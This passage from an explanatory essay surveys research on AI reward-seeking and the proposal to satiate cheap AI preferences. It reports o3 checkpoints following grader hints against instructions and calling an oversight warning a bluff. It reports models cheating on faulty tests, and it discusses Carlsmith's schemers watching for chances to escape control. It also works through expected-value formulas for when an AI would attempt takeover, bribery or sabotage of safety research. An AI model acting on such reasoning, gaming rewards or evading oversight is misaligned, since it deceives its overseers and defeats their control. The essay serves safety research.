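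The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. The researchers found a similar trend for harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training. When the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, the model's preferences changed much less.

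Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. For one coding choice, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 in the cheating version. Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller increase, from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version.

Reward-seeking can also appear without any new beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

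*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests with similar hints. Late in training, the model increasingly followed hints about a "reward", "score" or "grade", but not hints about a "cost" or "loss". It sometimes followed a hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned.

The two copies of the late checkpoint had opposite beliefs about which behavior the grader preferred, so these results show sensitivity to what a grader rewards. The researchers did not compare larger and smaller rewards for the same behavior, so it remains unknown whether the size of the reward matters. The 87% and the 9% could come from a model that breaks its promise for any reward or from one that does so only for a large reward.

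The nearest thing to a test of amount is a version of the toy environment that varied the stated chance of an audit. Suppose that following the hint gains G if nobody checks the answer and loses P if somebody does. If the chance of a check is a, following the hint pays when (1 − a)G > aP, or

a < G/(G + P).

A reward-maximizing model should stop following the hint once the audit rate passes this threshold. The late checkpoint reacted somewhat to the rate, but it still sometimes followed the hint when an audit was almost certain. Because the prompt named no penalty, the model may have assumed P was zero, in which case following the hint would increase its expected reward at any audit rate below 100%. In a related test, the prompt warned that a person would review the model's reasoning if it broke the user's instructions. The model sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

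### An experiment that would vary the amount

Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to test the effect of reward size. Every copy of a model would learn that the grader gives a bonus for finishing the task by any method and nothing for honestly reporting failure. Only the size of the bonus would differ between copies.

The test also needs a penalty that does not grow with the bonus. Without one, breaking the promise would earn more than keeping it at every bonus size. For example, a separate audit could catch one in five broken promises, cancel the bonus and subtract a penalty. With a bonus of B and a penalty of P, breaking the promise would earn 0.8B − 0.2P on average, while keeping it would earn nothing.

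| Copy | Bonus | Audit penalty | Average reward for breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | −3.2 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| D | 10 | 200 | −32 |

A model that maximizes expected reward should keep its promise in copies A and D and break it in B and C. If it also has a fixed reluctance to lie, it might break its promise only in C. A model that cares only about which behavior the grader rewards should act the same way in all four copies. Copies A and D pose the same problem at different scales, so different behavior in them would suggest that the model is reacting to the numerals, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

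The researchers would need to check that each copy remembered the amounts during the task, because Højmark and colleagues found that in some settings models often failed to recall the invented facts. The documents should also mention what ordinary tasks earn, because Marks and Vollberg's ratings suggest that a single amount may have little effect if the model has nothing to compare it with.

A simpler experiment could do the same for stated rewards by having the sponsor in Zhou and Ackerman's competition promise the same medical treatment for 10, 1,000 or 100,000 patients. The instruction to try hard would again show whether the judges could detect better work. Writing some of the amounts in words would help separate the effect of their size from that of the numerals.

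## Whether satisfying an AI's cheap preferences would make it safer

In the proposed experiment, a large enough bonus would tempt a reward-maximizing model to break its promise, but developers could also use rewards to remove temptation. Satiation means giving an AI nearly all it wants of something that is cheap to provide, so that it gains little by misbehaving to get more. As with the effort threshold, when little reward is left to gain, even a modest cost or risk can make an action not worth taking.

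### Small, bounded and granted rewards

Suppose an AI can either cooperate, which is worth S to it, or try to take what it wants by force or deception. The attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. Success is worth M and failure is worth nothing, so the attempt is worthwhile when

pM − c > S.

The table compares three cases with a 50% chance of success and a cost of 0.001.

| Reward | Success (M) | Cooperation (S) | Average value of an attempt | Best choice |
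|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01 | 0 | 0.004 | Attempt |
| Bounded at 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.499 | Attempt |
| Bounded at 1 and mostly granted | 1 | 0.99 | 0.499 | Cooperate |

A small reward deters misbehavior only if misbehavior costs more than it brings in. If the cost in the first row were 0.01, the AI would not misbehave. With a bound, the AI gains nothing from taking more than a certain amount, but an AI far below the bound still has a lot to gain. Granting most of the reward in return for cooperation leaves the AI little to gain from misbehaving and something to lose. This works at any scale. If M and S in the last row were 100 times smaller, cooperation would still be worth more than the attempt (0.0099 versus 0.004).

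### How much scheming costs

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined part of the effort that misbehavior requires. A schemer is a model that performs well in training because this will help it gain power later. It has to work out that good performance serves its goal and keep checking whether it could now escape human control. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it needs cover stories that hold up under investigation.

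People who worry most about schemers tend to expect this extra reasoning to take little effort. Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision to play along, but less so for the checking. He compares a closely monitored model to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police constantly set traps. A model that checks too often neglects its task and loses reward, but one that waits too long gives people time to improve their defenses.

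Carlsmith also roughly estimates that scheming uses about 0.1% of a model's computation, assuming the model performs up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input and spends ten of them deciding to play along. A schemer may save parameters by having a simpler goal, but he puts that saving at no more than 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more, though both effects could be too small to influence training. The estimate leaves out checking and sabotage, and a model with memory might need to make the decision only once.

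If using 0.1% of its computation to reason about how to win a prize lowered an agent's task reward from 1 to 0.999, a prize worth 0.01 would justify that reasoning whenever the chance of success exceeded 10%. Keeping the prize small is therefore weak protection by itself. Developers can make the attempt less worthwhile with time pressure, limits on computation and better traps, but strict limits also make the model less useful.

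### The satiation proposal

Alex Mallen proposes satiation in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). He compares some unintended AI preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can drive people to steal if they have no other way to eat.

The main candidate for an easily satisfied preference is fitness-seeking, which means wanting reward or something else closely tied to what training and deployment select for. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), such an AI might want a high reward for the whole episode, strong reinforcement of a single action, or influence over how the deployed model behaves. Reward is easy to provide, and developers could even compute a training update from a perfect score and apply it to a copy that they never deploy. Influence over the deployed model is harder to grant because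 developers would have to give up some control.

Mallen suggests finding the right payment as follows:

1. Choose a task similar to those the AI will do in deployment.
2. Fix a neutral outcome that the AI will receive if developers catch it misbehaving, such as no payment or its average reward from recent training.
3. Choose a satiation fraction U, such as 0.99.
4. Offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble gives it the cheap outcome it wants most with probability U, and otherwise the neutral outcome. Adjust the payment until the AI is indifferent.
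5. Repeat this on other tasks to learn how the required payment varies.
6. In deployment, make the payment after each task unless there is evidence that the AI undermined human control.

The guaranteed option can also include a small bonus for good work. The fourth step is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for defining utility. If the neutral outcome has utility 0 and the best cheap outcome has utility 1, the payment has utility U.

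The offers have to be real, so the method only works for preferences that developers can satisfy separately for each task. An AI might want its parameters stored forever, for instance. Developers will either store them or not, so they can't honestly offer the AI a different outcome in each trial. They would have to rely on hypothetical questions or the AI's own reports.

Suppose the AI believes with probability q that developers will pay as promised. If a broken promise is worth nothing, cooperation has an expected utility of qU. Subversion succeeds with probability p and gives the AI the best outcome, while failure gives it nothing. Leaving out the bonus and the cost of the attempt, subversion is worthwhile only if

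p > qU.

With U at 0.99 and q at 80%, the chance of success must exceed 0.792, or about 79%.

| Utility of the payment (U) | Confidence in payment (q) | Chance of success needed for subversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 72% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 79% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 49.5% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 99% |

These thresholds also depend on how often failed attempts are caught. If half went unnoticed and the AI still expected its usual payment in those cases, the 79% threshold would fall to about 66%.

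Mallen applies the idea to a scenario by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. In it, developers catch an AI breaking rules to get reward and train against the behavior. Each round of training favors misbehavior that is harder to detect, until the AI becomes strong enough to take control. A satiated AI would have less reason to break the rules, and would need much better odds of success before a takeover was worth the risk.

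### Whether a satisfied AI would still work

An AI that already has 99% of what it wants may become lazy. In the earlier effort example, an agent offered a reward of 100 put in 7.8 units of effort. If it received 99 in advance and only the last 1 depended on success, it would put in none.

Mallen replies that a pure reward-seeker should, in theory, work just as hard for a small bonus, but this is true only if it has no preference for less effort. He adds that if satiation did make an AI lazy, its desire for reward would probably also be too weak to drive a takeover. This is reasonable for misbehavior that takes effort, but a lazy AI might still pretend to have finished a task because that is easier than doing it.

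His more promising reply is that the desire for reward may make the work worse. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it has found a spilled bag of food. Similarly, an AI that wants high scores may do good work when people can check it and convincing but poor work when they can't. Safety research is hard to check, so an AI that also wants to help might do it better without worrying about its score. In that case, developers could drop the bonus altogether. Mallen recommends measuring how satiating an AI affects its usefulness before doing it widely.

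Developers could also train the AI to work hard while satiated, but this might teach it to want more. Mallen compares the problem to "hedonic adaptation", people's tendency to get used to good fortune. Suppose the AI values cooperation at 0.98 and a successful takeover at 1. By attempting a takeover, it risks losing 0.98 to gain 0.02, so the possible loss is 49 times the possible gain. If training makes the AI care intensely about the last 0.02, that ratio shrinks and the same reward for cooperating does less to deter a takeover attempt.

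Developers could repeat the indifference test during training and adjust what they give the AI. This would work unless training had left the AI with no desire that developers could satisfy at little expense. Mallen accepts that trying hard and being easy to satisfy may be fundamentally at odds.

### Ambitious preferences left in charge

An AI that wants long-term power can't be satiated. Mallen gives the example of an AI whose motivations are 90% cheap to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the cheap motivations are satisfied, the ambitious ones may guide most of its remaining choices. He notes a similar problem in politics, where people who no longer struggle for food have more time to organize a rebellion.

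But the AI would still want to keep its payment. Suppose a takeover is the only way to achieve its ambitious goal and would also give it all the reward it wants. With the payment's value U at 0.99 and q at 80%, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.71, so the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 71%. If the payment were worth only 0.2, the threshold would be 14%.

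The case for satiation is weaker when nobody can detect the sabotage. Before satiation, poor work might have reduced the AI's reward. Afterward, its reward no longer depends much on quality, so even a weak ambition could lead it to sabotage safety research. Mallen accepts that this could sometimes be a decisive reason not to satiate an AI. He would want evidence from audits that cheap preferences explain nearly all of its misbehavior, though he also suggests satiating only some copies as a hedge.

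Evidence about an AI's preferences is hard to get. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied o3 recalls that people often called the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and found the results less worrying for that reason. He thought "we can't tell what it is". A schemer could behave the same way during training.

An AI's cheap preferences may also change. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that one copy of an AI could adopt an ambitious goal during deployment and spread it to other copies through shared memory or messages. It suggests repeating audits and limiting communication between copies, because an AI's motives may change during deployment.

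### Disbelief and overconfidence

An AI has good reason to doubt developers' promises because they control much of what it sees and learns. They could even have planted its apparent memory of earlier payments. Mallen proposes that developers keep every promise, including those made in experiments, and set up systems that make it hard for them to back out.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) argues that a generous offer can partly make up for low credibility. Under the formula for subversion, if the AI is 50% confident that it will receive the payment, raising U from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the threshold from 25% to 49.5%. But U can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed the AI's confidence in the promise.

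Credibility also matters when someone else makes an offer. An AI with cheap preferences is easy to bribe, and *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that a person or another AI could promise it reward for helping to overthrow the developers. A satiated AI would gain only 1% more from such an offer than from the developers' own. But if it thought the developers were 80% likely to keep their promise and the rival 85% likely, the rival's offer would still be worth more to it.

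Overconfidence is a separate problem because the AI compares the threshold with its own estimate of its chance of success. An AI with a 30% chance of success that believes its chance is 90% would attack even if the threshold were 79%. The indifference test might not reveal this error because it tells the AI the odds, and the AI may be less accurate when it has to judge its own abilities. By raising the threshold, satiation would still prevent some of these attacks. An AI that mistook 30% for 60% would attack if the threshold were 40%, but not if it were 79%. Mallen presents satiation as a complement to monitoring, which would still be needed to stop the attacks that satiation did not prevent.

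A very capable AI might correctly expect a takeover to succeed. Taking control could then be the most reliable way to secure even a modest reward, because people might later decide not to provide it. *Making deals with early schemers*, which proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves, predicts that AIs powerful enough to take over would refuse such deals for a similar reason. Mallen therefore sees satiation only as a way to get through a limited period.

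### A small trial with Claude

Mallen tried a version of the indifference test on Claude Opus 4.6. He gave the model a draft of his proposal and asked it to explain the role of the Stamp Act in the American Revolution. He let it choose between a $50 donation to a charity, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90% chance of having its strongest cheap preference satisfied.

In the first of two conversations, the second option, a gamble, was worth at most $50, so the donation was better in money terms even without the bonus. Claude chose the donation but doubted that it had stable preferences. Mallen then raised the limit to $60, which made the gamble worth up to $54 on average, compared with $50 or $55 for the donation. This time Claude answered the history question and declined to choose.

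Two conversations can't establish what the model wants, and the trial did not vary the guaranteed payment to find the point at which the model was indifferent. Claude had also read an essay that described such preferences as unintended. According to a summary of its reasoning in the second conversation, Claude denied that it "secretly wants a number to go up", and Mallen thinks this suggests it saw these preferences as undesirable. Even a clear choice would not have shown that the payment could motivate the model, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. In the transcript, Claude chose the Against Malaria Foundation to receive the payment, but the article reports a donation to GiveDirectly.

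### Training in a preference that developers can satisfy

A model may cheat out of habit, in which case there is no desire for developers to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) therefore proposes giving the model a single, controlled desire for a high score before reinforcement learning begins. If flawed rewards then encourage cheating, training should strengthen this desire instead of a more dangerous one. In deployment, developers would satisfy the desire by guaranteeing the model the highest score.

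The first test in *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI that wants a score of 1 and doesn't care about scoring higher. Guaranteeing PRISM-4 a score of 1 therefore gives it the maximum reward. They then trained the model on 200 examples of PRISM-4 reasoning about its score and cheating when it had no guarantee.

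The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems. Each had a faulty test that a correct solution would fail, so the model could earn the reward only by cheating. They compared this method with inoculation prompting, which asks a model to cheat during training in the hope that it will not cheat unless asked. The table shows how often the models cheated on new problems.

| Method | Cheating after training |
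|---|---|
| PRISM-4 documents and examples, score guaranteed | About 10% |
| PRISM-4 documents only, score guaranteed | About 100% |
| General request to cheat during training | About 50% |
| Request to use one specific cheat during training | About 0% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models in the last two rows had no preparatory training. Developers can also write the specific request only if they know in advance how the model will cheat, in which case they could probably detect and penalize the cheating directly. The 200 PRISM-4 examples had a similar advantage, since they used the same cheat that reinforcement learning later rewarded.

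The result is also only weak evidence that the guarantee satisfied a desire. In one of the published training examples, PRISM-4 reasons that it would write an honest solution if its score were already guaranteed, so the model may have learned how this character behaves. The test used only ten new problems, and the researchers did not try partial guarantees. If a guaranteed score of 0.9 reduced cheating more than one of 0.3, that would be better evidence that the size of the guarantee mattered.

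The experiment also could not show whether satiation makes a model less useful, because every training problem was flawed and taught no useful skill. *Fail safe(r) at alignment* suggests that a model might associate its new abilities with seeking a score, and then fail to use them once it no longer cared about the score.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

Guaranteeing reward is useful only if the AI wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argues that training will probably not make reward an AI's main goal. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot receives reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them and they help it succeed.

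Training that selects agents for earning high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, though some argue that it should. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing humans who mainly pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward.

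A guaranteed reward wouldn't give a robot that cared about clearing away trash anything it wanted. The robot might even avoid pressing its own reward button, because that could change its values and leave the trash where it was. Developers might still find something else it wanted that was easy to provide, since they can use the indifference test without assuming that the robot wants reward.

Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment. He expects capable agents to value reward somewhat, but less than they value other things. He also leaves open how starting from a language model would change the result. This matters because a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it could already have the thoughts that reinforcement learning would need to strengthen.

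*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) offers a reply that accepts much of Turner's account. Under this model, a motivation gains influence if it leads to behavior that training reinforces. A reward-seeker, a schemer, and an AI with a suitable collection of narrower motives and habits can all earn the highest possible reward. Developers therefore can't tell from high reward alone which of these they have trained.

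The answer depends on other considerations, which point in different directions. Reward-seeking and scheming are simple goals that apply everywhere, which may make them easier to learn than a long list of habits. Many long-term goals could lead to scheming. But a reward-seeker can act faster than a schemer because it can skip the schemer's extra reasoning, and habits are faster still. The order of events also matters, because if developers punish a form of cheating early on, the model may never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

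Varied training may favor reward-seeking, because a habit learned in one environment often fails in another. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this in a simple mathematical model in which an AI either reasons about reward or uses skills specific to the task. Training can favor reasoning about reward if it works better from the start or improves faster. Adding environments usually helps it, provided it transfers between them at least as well as the task-specific skills do. The model assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which the paper calls unrealistic.

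*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives a more general rule, borrowed from evolutionary biology. Over a training step, the average level of any trait in a model's outputs changes by the covariance between that trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. Reasoning about reward can therefore spread because it tends to appear in successful answers, even if it did not cause the success. The same is true of any other trait, so the rule supports Turner's point about red objects as well as the case for reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

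Experiments on actual models have had mixed results. Højmark and colleagues found that the grader's influence on o3 grew during training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Whether a guaranteed reward would appeal to a model may therefore depend on how its developers trained it.

Models of selection also cover little of what an AI might come to want by thinking about its own goals, an omission that *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) calls important. Developers who relied on satiation would need to repeat the indifference test during deployment, because what satisfied an AI at first might not satisfy it later.
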